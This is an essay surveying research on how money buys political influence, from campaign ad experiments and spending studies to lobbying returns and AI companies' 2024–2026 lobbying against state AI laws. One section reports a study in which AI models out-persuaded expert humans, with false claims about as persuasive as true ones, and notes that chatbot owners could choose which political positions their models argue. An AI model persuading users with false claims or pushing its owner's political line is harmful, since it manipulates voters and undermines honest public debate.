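Campaigns can persuade voters for less money by finding out which advertisements work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements on survey participants. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The researchers had every experiment in the archive, so the campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful results.

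On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, close to the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found in 2016. In lower-level races, the average was 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. Advertisements were commonly 50% more or less effective than average. Nobody could reliably pick the better ones in advance, because features such as a negative tone or an appeal to anger predicted little, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

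An advertisement that is 50% more persuasive than average would cut the cost of winning a vote through television from $170 to about $113. Testing advertisements helps rich campaigns most, because a test costs the same however often the winning advertisement runs. Suppose a $50,000 test finds an advertisement that is 50% better. A campaign that then spends $10 million on airtime gains the equivalent of another $5 million in airtime, while one that spends $60,000 gains the equivalent of only $30,000, which is less than the test cost. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money, and their simulations suggest that campaigns might do best by spending more than 10% of their media budgets on testing.

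They expect the effects to be much smaller outside a survey, because people can then look away. Several of them worked for Swayable, which sells these tests, but their agreement with the company let them publish whatever they found.

### Whether AI persuasion is cheaper

AI could change the price by replacing an advertisement with a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group had a neutral, non-political chat.

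Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them 5.9 points further. Elite debaters, including four world champions, also did worse than AI, even though they chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

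Most of the effect faded, as it does with ordinary campaigning. When the researchers asked participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

By a rough calculation, using AI instead of canvassers would cut the cost of each conversation by more than 90%, if running the AI costs little. This might lower the price of a vote. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and canvassers £140 an hour, so each conversation cost about £2.80 for the participant's time and £33 for the canvasser's.

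That makes AI much cheaper than paid canvassers, but perhaps no cheaper than television. Kalla and Broockman's 0.58-point estimate means that 100 personal contacts near a general election produce about 1.2 net votes. If AI's advantage over people in changing votes is the same as in changing opinions, 12.9 to 7.3, then 100 conversations would produce about two net votes for £280. Each vote would cost around £140, or $180 at $1.30 to the pound, compared with $170 for television. In a primary, where the average contact moves about seven times as many voters, the cost per vote would fall to roughly $26.

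These prices rest on a large assumption, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policies and did not measure votes or turnout. People often lack firm opinions on policies or a party label to follow, while voters in a general election have both. The participants had also chosen to take online surveys for money, and an undecided voter may not want to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a machine. Someone with a fortune could pay people to listen, but rivals could do the same with equally good models.

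The fourth experiment did measure behaviour, but with little at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants were asked again about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Campaigns that depend on small donors might find AI useful for fundraising, but a billionaire donor would gain little from this.

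The owners of popular chatbots may have less need to buy attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies can decide which positions their models argue for. This influence would come from controlling the product, so a rich investor without a chatbot could not simply buy the same influence. No one has yet tested how much a company could change an election this way, or how many users would leave if they noticed.

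### Donors, lobbyists and lawmakers

Donations might also buy influence by giving donors access to lawmakers, even if they change no votes. Kalla and Broockman tested this in an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members of the organisation who had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors and did not mention the donations to the rest. Offices that were told about the donations were three to four times as likely to send a senior person to the meeting.

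Every office received a request on behalf of the same kind of people, so the difference must come from the mention of money. The lag is short, because a past donation can help as soon as someone asks for a meeting. But the experiment measured who came to the meeting, not what they did afterwards.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments in two state legislatures in which legislators were chosen at random to be lobbied. They found no detectable effect on lawmakers' behaviour.

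Together, the two studies suggest that access to lawmakers is easier to buy than their decisions. Whether access leads to favourable decisions remains unclear, because nobody has followed the same donors from a meeting to a vote. The settings also differed, with the lobbying experiments in state legislatures and the donor experiment in Congress. A short lobbying effort may have little effect on a legislator who hears from many other people about the same bill, so the results may not apply to a company that lobbies for years or whose employees help to write the bill.

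The null result is also compatible with Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a subsidy to allies, because an experiment that measured only whether lobbying changed minds would not detect the extra work that allies do.

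## Election records: does spending more win more votes?

Experiments on single advertisements and meetings don't measure the effect of a whole campaign's spending, but election records cover thousands of contests in which one side outspent the other. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2016) found that the major parties' votes rose almost linearly with their money in House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014.

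The correlation between spending and votes makes spending look more effective than it is. Donors who want access to lawmakers prefer to back likely winners, so popular candidates raise more money, but they would have won more votes even without it.

Spending by incumbents, the politicians who already hold the seat, distorts the records in the opposite direction, because safe incumbents barely need to campaign while threatened ones raise all the money they can. Suppose a senator spends $2 million when she wins with 65% of the vote and $20 million when she wins with 51%. Comparing only those figures would make it look as if the extra $18 million reduced her vote share by 14 points. Researchers have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so they look for differences in spending that are unrelated to how well a candidate is doing.

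### Challengers, incumbents and rematches

In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), Jacobson studied the House and Senate elections of 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending had a much greater effect on the vote than incumbents' spending. One explanation is that voters already know the incumbent, while the challenger has to pay to become known. But incumbents also tend to spend more when they are at risk of losing, which could produce the same pattern even if their money worked just as well as challengers' money.

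The political scientists Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno made this objection. They predicted each incumbent's spending from the amount he or she spent in the previous election, which should depend less on the current threat. In a 1990 reply, Jacobson criticised their model and presented new evidence for his original finding.

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. If a challenger spends $200,000 and gets 40% of the vote, then spends $700,000 in the rematch and gets 42%, her character and the district's loyalties can't explain the two-point gain unless they changed too. Levitt's estimates of the effect of challengers' spending were about a tenth the size of earlier ones. He concluded that spending by either candidate had an extremely small effect on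 results.

Rematches may understate what money can do for a newcomer. A challenger who has already run a full campaign is better known the second time, so she gains less from spending money to introduce herself to voters. Her prospects may also have changed since the first contest, and donors would take that into account.

*Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* (Gerber, 1998) used instruments, which are causes of spending that should affect votes only through spending. One was a candidate's personal wealth, since rich candidates can fund a campaign even if donors expect them to lose. Gerber found that an extra dollar had roughly the same effect for incumbents and challengers. Unlike Levitt, he thought equalising the candidates' spending could cause significantly more incumbents to lose. His method fails if wealth also wins votes in other ways, for example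 because a rich candidate is already famous in business.

### Advertising across media-market borders

More recent studies avoid some of these problems by looking at television advertising, which can differ between neighbouring places for reasons unrelated to their politics. American regulators assign nearly every county to one media market, and campaigns buy airtime for a whole market at once. Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each, but they belong to different markets. A campaign that buys more airtime in one of these markets reaches more voters in one county than in the other, and neither county is large enough to have much influence on where the campaign advertises.

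Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared pairs of counties like these in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Their turnout results show how badly simple comparisons can mislead. Across all the border counties, a standard increase in advertising was associated with a 2.2 percentage point increase in turnout. When they compared only neighbouring counties, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that campaigns had advertised where people were more likely to vote anyway.

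Advertising still affected which candidate people voted for, though by less than the simple comparison suggested. If the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's lead grew by about half a percentage point. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found that future advertising did not appear to change past results, which would have meant that their method was picking up something other than the effect of advertising.

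They calculated that advertising changed about 2.2 million voting decisions in 2008. Barack Obama and John McCain together spent an estimated $366 million on television, or about $170 per vote, the figure Allcott and colleagues cited. Much of the advertising's effect cancelled out. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by a little more than 500,000 votes, too few to change the result.

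Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), extended the border comparison to less prominent offices. They studied more than 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018 and measured how many more times each side's advertisements aired than its opponent's in the last two months of the campaign. In presidential races, a lead of 100 airings was associated with an extra 0.158 percentage points of vote share in a simple comparison, but only 0.018 points when they compared neighbouring counties, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from differences between places.

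The table gives their border-county estimates. The third column shows how much vote share changes when the lead in ad airings goes from unusually large for Republicans to unusually large for Democrats.

| Office | Points gained per 100 extra airings | Points between unusually large leads | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 0.5 | $365 |
| Senate | 0.038 | 1.0 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 1.35 | $125 |
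| House | 0.084 | 0.9 | Not estimated |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | 1.6 | Not estimated |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 1.5 | Not estimated |

Each ad airing in a race for state attorney general shifted vote share about ten times as much as one in a presidential race. Voters know much less about the candidates for lower offices. In one set of surveys, nearly half of respondents could not say whether House candidates were liberal or conservative. The larger effect in lower races fits the theory, which Kalla and Broockman tested with canvassers, that campaigns persuade most when voters have little other information. A donor who wants to change state AI laws may therefore get more for each dollar in state races than in national ones.

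The two border studies nearly agree about the size of the effect in presidential races, although their prices per vote differ. Sides and colleagues used advertising costs from 2016, while Spenkuch and Toniatti used spending from 2008. They disagree more seriously about how advertising works. Using records of individual voters, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that advertising brought out one party's supporters and kept some of the other party's at home, which could explain most of its effect. Sides and colleagues found no consistent effect on the balance of Democrats and Republicans who voted. Persuasion also explains better than turnout does why advertising works best in races for lower offices, since supporters who turn out to vote for president usually vote in the other races too.

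Advertising can affect an election within two months, and probably sooner. The effect fades, as it did in Kalla and Broockman's studies. In a Texas experiment that Spenkuch and Toniatti cite, the change in opinion had almost vanished after one to two weeks.

### Votes are cheaper where campaigns spend less

Campaigns in the United States spend so much that an extra dollar may win fewer votes there than elsewhere. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) covers parliamentary elections in France and Britain between 1993 and 2017. Both countries cap candidates' spending and ban political advertisements on television and radio. In a French district of 100,000 people, the cap is now about €53,000.

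A French ban on company donations helps separate the effect of money from candidates' popularity. Parliament passed the ban in January 1995, and it first applied at the 1997 election, which came earlier than expected. Some candidates had relied heavily on company donations in 1993, while others in the same party had not. Those who lost more company money spent less and did relatively worse at the polls.

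In both countries, a one-percentage-point increase in a candidate's share of all the money spent in a district was associated with a 0.2 to 0.3 point increase in their share of the vote. That extra point of spending share cost €500 to €1,000. Each extra vote cost between €2 and €93, depending on the party, country and year. Extreme parties paid up to ten times as much per extra vote as mainstream ones, partly because of the stigma attached to voting for extreme parties.

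Bekkouche and colleagues found that each extra euro bought fewer votes as spending rose, and they argue that this helps explain the small effects found in the United States. They also found that when an incumbent spent more for reasons unrelated to the race, more challengers ran and they spent more too. The size of the effect in France is still open to question, since François, Visser and Wilner (2022) used the same financing reforms to study it and called it "petit" (small) in their paper's title.

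### What an extra $10 million might do

The estimates by Sides and colleagues make it possible to calculate roughly what an extra $10 million of television advertising would achieve in a general election. The gain in vote share is:

gain = (airings bought ÷ number of media markets) × (points per 100 airings ÷ 100)

This assumes that all the money goes on broadcast television in the last two months, that the rival doesn't respond, and that each airing works as well as the one before. The table uses two prices per airing. The first is about $650, the average in 2015–16, when campaigns paid more than $2.75 billion for over 4.25 million airings. The second is a hypothetical $2,000, because airtime in a large city costs much more than the average. The table also assumes that the House district lies within one media market and that the Senate candidate must advertise in five.

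| Race | Price per airing | Extra airings in each market | Calculated gain in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | $650 | 15,400 | 12.9 points |
| House | $2,000 | 5,000 | 4.2 points |
| Senate | $650 | 3,100 | 1.2 points |
| Senate | $2,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 points |

The 12.9-point figure is not credible. The calculation assumes a lead of 15,400 airings, more than twice the largest lead in any House race in the data (about 7,400). To broadcast that many advertisements in two months, stations in one market would have to show about ten every hour, day and night, and voters would stop paying attention long before the end.

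The estimate of 4.2 points is for a lead of 5,000 airings, which is barely within the range of leads that have occurred. Most of the neighbouring counties in the study differed by a few hundred airings, so there is little evidence about the effect of a lead that large. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 2 to 6.4 points. A candidate who would otherwise lose 47% to 53% would win with a gain in the middle of that range but still lose with a gain at the bottom.

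The Senate estimates are more reliable because they require smaller leads. At $200 per vote, $10 million would bring in 50,000 votes, or one percentage point in a state where five million people vote. This is close to the 1.2 points in the table. Gaining one point changes the lead by two, because the rival loses a point as well. That would reverse a defeat by 49.5% to 50.5%, but not one by 48% to 52%.

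A donor would probably do better to divide the $10 million among five close House races. At $2,000 per airing, each candidate would get 1,000 extra airings and about 0.8 points of vote share. But rivals usually respond. Sides and colleagues found that diminishing returns set in only at very high levels of advertising, where candidates rarely gained a lead because they tended to match each other.

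### When states had to lift their limits

In January 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision ended bans on independent expenditures by companies and unions. *Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2012) uses the ruling as a natural experiment, because it forced 24 states to lift bans or caps on this spending, while the other 26 had never had any. The change in results in those 26 states shows roughly what would have happened in the 24 without the ruling. For example, if Republicans' chances of winning rose by 10 percentage points in the 24 states and by 6 in the other 26, the estimated effect of the ruling would be 4 points.

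*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) estimated that the Citizens United ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about 4 percentage points, or about four extra seats for every hundred contested. In several states the increase was 10 points or more. Republicans probably gained because the ruling released more money from companies than from unions. Independent spending doubled between 2006 and 2010 in states that had banned it, compared with states that had not, although figures exist for only 18 states.

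The earlier paper found an effect in the elections of November 2010, a little over nine months after the ruling. In North Carolina, one of the states that lost its ban, outside groups spent $2.6 million on that year's state elections. Three groups connected with Art Pope, who ran a chain of discount stores, spent about $1.9 million of that, or 72%. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races those groups targeted and took control of both chambers of the state legislature for the first time since 1870.

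Pope's groups may have chosen races that Republicans were already likely to win, and 2010 was a very good year for Republicans nationally. Comparing states removes the national swing only if the swing was equally strong in both groups of states. If voters turned against Democrats more sharply in the states with bans, the comparison would overstate the ruling's effect.

The new money may also have changed policy. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, states that lost their bans cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent and passed laws that made it harder to sue businesses. Their policies on unrelated subjects such as gun control did not change, which is hard to explain by a general shift to the right. *Money and State Politics* (Pastore, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about party control and policy, but it appeared in a college journal, which carries less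 weight.

Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022) also found that the affected states became friendlier to business, but that workers' incomes rose there too. They argue that the ruling increased competition for office by letting in companies that had no other way to influence politics. If they are right, a rich newcomer such as an AI company could use unlimited spending to challenge established industries, and other newcomers could use it against AI companies.

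### Whether winners repay their donors

A donor who helps elect a politician may still get nothing in return. The selection problem arises here too, because donors favour politicians who already agree with them. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* gives the example of energy companies that donated to Donald Trump and later benefited from one of his decisions. Trump had supported the industry since the start of his candidacy, so he might have made the same decision without their money.

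Researchers can use close elections to test whether companies benefit from funding winning candidates. Luck largely decides an almost tied race, so companies that backed narrow winners should resemble those that backed narrow losers. If winners repay their donors, the companies that backed them should do better after the election. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch made this comparison in *Quid Pro Quo* (2020) and found that companies did not, on average, benefit when a candidate they had funded won.

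*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found the opposite in close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections. Afterwards, the shares of companies that had backed the winner outperformed those of companies that had backed the loser by 1.7% to 6.8%. Special elections make it easier to isolate the effect of one result, because investors aren't reacting to hundreds of others on the same day. But there are few of them, so a few companies could strongly affect the estimate. Even a 1.7% effect also seems implausibly large for the election of one member of Congress.

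Another test is whether share prices move when the rules on donations change. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* describes regulators' decisions that immediately affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving. If donations had been buying valuable favours, the donor companies' share prices should have risen or fallen with each decision, but there was no apparent effect.

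Most of this evidence concerns ordinary campaign contributions, which the law keeps small. A politician may feel little obligation to a company that gave $10,000 but a large one to a donor whose super PAC spent $10 million on her race. Comparing winners with losers would also miss the influence that Chamon and Kaplan describe. A company that can frighten both candidates into supporting it gains the same whichever one wins.

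Share prices are a particularly poor way to detect favours to the largest AI companies. A government decision worth $1 billion to Nvidia would be a huge return on any political donation, but it would add less than 0.02% to the company's value of about $6 trillion. Nvidia's shares move by more than that on most days for reasons unrelated to politics.

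## Lobbying records: what firms get for their money

Share prices are too noisy to reveal a small favour to a large company, but lobbying records allow a more direct test. Since 1995, US law has required companies and lobbying firms to report how much they spend and what they lobby on, so researchers can compare the spending with what the government then did. Their results seem to conflict, since money hardly affected who won in one large study, while companies in another got back $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

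### Most lobbying campaigns fail

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government, each for four years. They chose the issues at random to avoid studying only the famous fights. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lobbying budgets and campaign contributions predicted outcomes poorly for both single groups and whole coalitions.

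One of the failures, described in the same project's *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), was a campaign to repeal a 3% federal tax on telecommunications. The phone companies hated the tax, and a junior member of Congress took up the cause, hoping for the credit if consumers saved millions of dollars. The proposal seemed to have every advantage but did not pass.

Existing policy was the main obstacle to change. On most important issues, somebody benefits from the current rules and will lobby to keep them, so the two sides can deadlock for years. A reviewer at PPI, a centrist Democratic think tank, nevertheless considers a 40% success rate high for Washington. The reviewer argues that policy tends to change suddenly and unpredictably after a long stalemate, so a group needs the patience and money to keep lobbying until then. If so, wealth helps a company wait, and a four-year study would miss some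 of the benefit.

The study may understate the influence of money for two other reasons. Rich groups may have shaped the existing rules long before the study began, and then needed only to defend them. Companies tend to lobby hardest when they are in trouble, just as incumbents spend most when they might lose. This makes lobbying look less effective than it is.

### A return of 22,000%

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) studies one provision of a tax law that Congress passed in October 2004. At the time, American companies paid US tax on many of their foreign profits only when they brought the money home. The provision gave them a year to bring it home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%.

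According to newspaper figures quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 large companies spent $283 million lobbying for the provision and saved more than $62 billion in tax. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) reports that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for it in 2003 and 2004 and gained more than $2 billion. The new law came less than two years after Eli Lilly's spending began.

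The calculation attributes the entire tax saving to lobbying, which is right only if the provision had no chance of passing without it. It also assumes that the companies would otherwise have brought the same profits home at the full rate, when many would have left the money abroad and postponed the tax. Because the researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded, their result can't show what companies earn from lobbying on average. Mazza cautioned that nobody knows whether the return is typical, since the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. A radio report from WFIT (2012) pointed out that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

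### How a small change in the odds can pay

Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. On average, it pays when:

increase in the chance of winning × value of winning > cost of lobbying

The companies spent $283 million lobbying for the tax holiday, about 0.46% of the $62 billion they stood to gain. They would have broken even if lobbying had raised the chance of passage by 0.46 percentage points, for example from 20% to 20.46%.

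| Increase in the chance of passing | Expected tax saving | Saving per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $62 million | $0.22 |
| 0.46 points | $283 million | $1 |
| 1 point | $620 million | $2.19 |
| 10 points | $6.2 billion | $22 |
| 100 points | $62 billion | $219 |

The famous 22,000% return is the last row, in which lobbying turns an impossible law into a certain one.

Karam Kang estimated a more realistic return in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), using energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but the policies were worth so much to the companies that their lobbying still returned more than 130% on average.

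The two bodies of research are therefore compatible. A study of 98 issues could not detect a change of half a percentage point, and even a large experiment would probably miss it. If 5% of bills normally pass, researchers would need roughly 30,000 bills with lobbying and 30,000 without to detect a half-point increase reliably. The experiments in state legislatures that found no effect on lawmakers could have missed an effect that was well worth paying for.

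*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found that companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. A year is a short time for a change in what a company owes the government. But the same companies may also have hired better tax advisers, so lobbying may not explain all of the difference.

High average returns on lobbying do not mean that a company would gain twice as much by spending twice as much. Another $283 million spent lobbying for the tax holiday might have achieved nothing, because the same senators would have heard the same arguments again. This could help explain Tullock's puzzle, since companies have no reason to spend more once extra spending stops working.

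AI companies have so much at stake that lobbying can be worthwhile even if it changes the odds only slightly. If a one-month delay in releasing a model would cost Anthropic $1 billion, for example, its $2.11 million of lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for itself by reducing the chance of such a delay by 0.21 percentage points.

### Whom lobbyists know

A company may hire a lobbyist for expertise or for connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists knew as much about policy and procedure as before, but they had lost a contact in power. The revenue they brought in fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

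*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that lobbyists tend to follow politicians from one subject to another. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist with ties to that senator becomes more likely to work on defence, whereas a lobbyist who relied only on expertise would stay with health. Lobbyists with expertise earned a premium, but those with connections earned a larger one.

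Both studies measure what clients will pay, and clients may overestimate what a famous contact can do for them. Demand for contacts can rise quickly. Ballard Partners, whose founder raised money for Trump in Florida, earned $25.1 million from federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, up from $4.8 million a year earlier, according to O'Dwyer's *Friends in High Places* (2025). Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner is a hunting friend of Donald Trump Jr., went from no federal lobbying revenue to $7.1 million.

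Connections are especially valuable when officials decide case by case. Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Financial Times that even written AI policy in the US was more like letters to a single company than rules for everyone. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported his remarks in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

Nvidia's chip exports show how quickly a company can win a favorable government decision and how little it may gain from it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers,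 but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China, and by November members of both parties were trying to put stricter export controls into law.

### How fast a company can hire

A rich company new to lobbying can assemble a team within a year. OpenAI reported three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to an OpenSecrets newsletter. *AI Lobby Expands* notes that OpenAI's outside lobbyists included Norm Coleman, a former US senator.

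The general supply of lobbyists has kept up with demand so far. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. Most had probably worked on other subjects before. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and that over 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time.

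Lobbyists with a particular connection are much scarcer. A president has only so many close friends and former aides, and a lobbying firm may turn away a client whose aims conflict with those of an existing one. Shortages are most likely just after power changes hands, when many companies want the same people. A company's lobbying team built around one party can lose much of its value in a single election. Lau and colleagues report that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists before Huang's testimony to congressional committees in early December.

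### What AI companies report

Three leading AI companies have increased their lobbying several times over since 2024. The table gives their spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.1 (January to September) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

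The quarterly figures come from Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Infobae. Nvidia's 2025 total is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's is from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*. OpenAI's annual figures and Anthropic's 2024 figure are less certain because they come from PowerMap (2026), a little-known website.

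Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its third-quarter spending was slightly more than that of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined, although Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety online and other matters that have little to do with AI.

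POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' total for that quarter at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying can't explain the gap, because it doesn't change the sum of the three reports.

More likely, POGO counted payments to outside lobbying firms twice, once from the companies' reports and once from the firms'. POGO's growth rate of 23% implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, which is also about $1.7 million more than the companies reported. Counting regular payments twice would produce a steady gap like this. If POGO double-counted, its total of $37 million since the start of 2024 is also too high.

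The organisations spending this money have different and sometimes opposing aims. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says that Anthropic concentrates on export controls and safety standards, while OpenAI gives more weight to copyright, energy and infrastructure. Some organisations lobby against AI companies. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid more to registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government.

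### The campaign to override state AI laws

Many technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, saying that 50 different sets of rules would slow them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to another, unrelated bill, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

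The president acted faster than Congress. On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate vote, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". But an executive order does not have the force of a statute, and officials were slow to carry this one out. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but that the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days, was still stalled in May.

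Legal pressure may have had some effect in Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and xAI, Musk's AI company, both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

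Supporters of preemption in Congress had to keep making bigger concessions for less in return. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that combined preemption with protections for children and measures to hold down electricity bills. House Republican leaders endorsed it, but they needed Democratic votes in the Senate, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

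In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

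States meanwhile kept passing their own AI laws, including one in Connecticut on 1 May. An analyst warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that each new law made preemption harder.

The midterms then moved Congress further from what the companies wanted. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal law override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, a campaign that had started with a ten-year ban was facing a bill that would preserve the strictest state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate on 1 December the head of a technology industry association still called for a consistent national standard, while a Republican state lawmaker from Utah objected even to a three-year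 freeze.

### Blocking compared with passing

Opponents of a bill need to stop it only once, while its supporters have to win at every stage. Suppose a bill must get through five stages, such as committees, floor votes and the president's signature, and has a 70% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Supporters who guarantee success at one stage raise that to 24%, while opponents who block one stage reduce it to zero.

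The preemption fight broadly fits this pattern. Companies with large budgets and a friendly White House could not get a preemption law through Congress when state officials and consumer groups opposed it. Civil society groups that lobby on AI usually spend at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying, AI is now a major*.

But the fight doesn't cleanly show whether money is better at blocking laws than passing them, because AI money also went to the other side. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called federal preemption "too blunt" and that the company gave at least $40 million to a political group that opposes it. The 99 to 1 vote also suggests that the original ban was too unpopular to pass, whatever either side had spent.

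The companies did better at preventing federal rules. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that the industry had lost publicly on preemption but that very little other regulation had changed. She attributes much of that lack of change to the industry's lobbying, and Public Citizen also argues that lobbyists have held back federal regulation.

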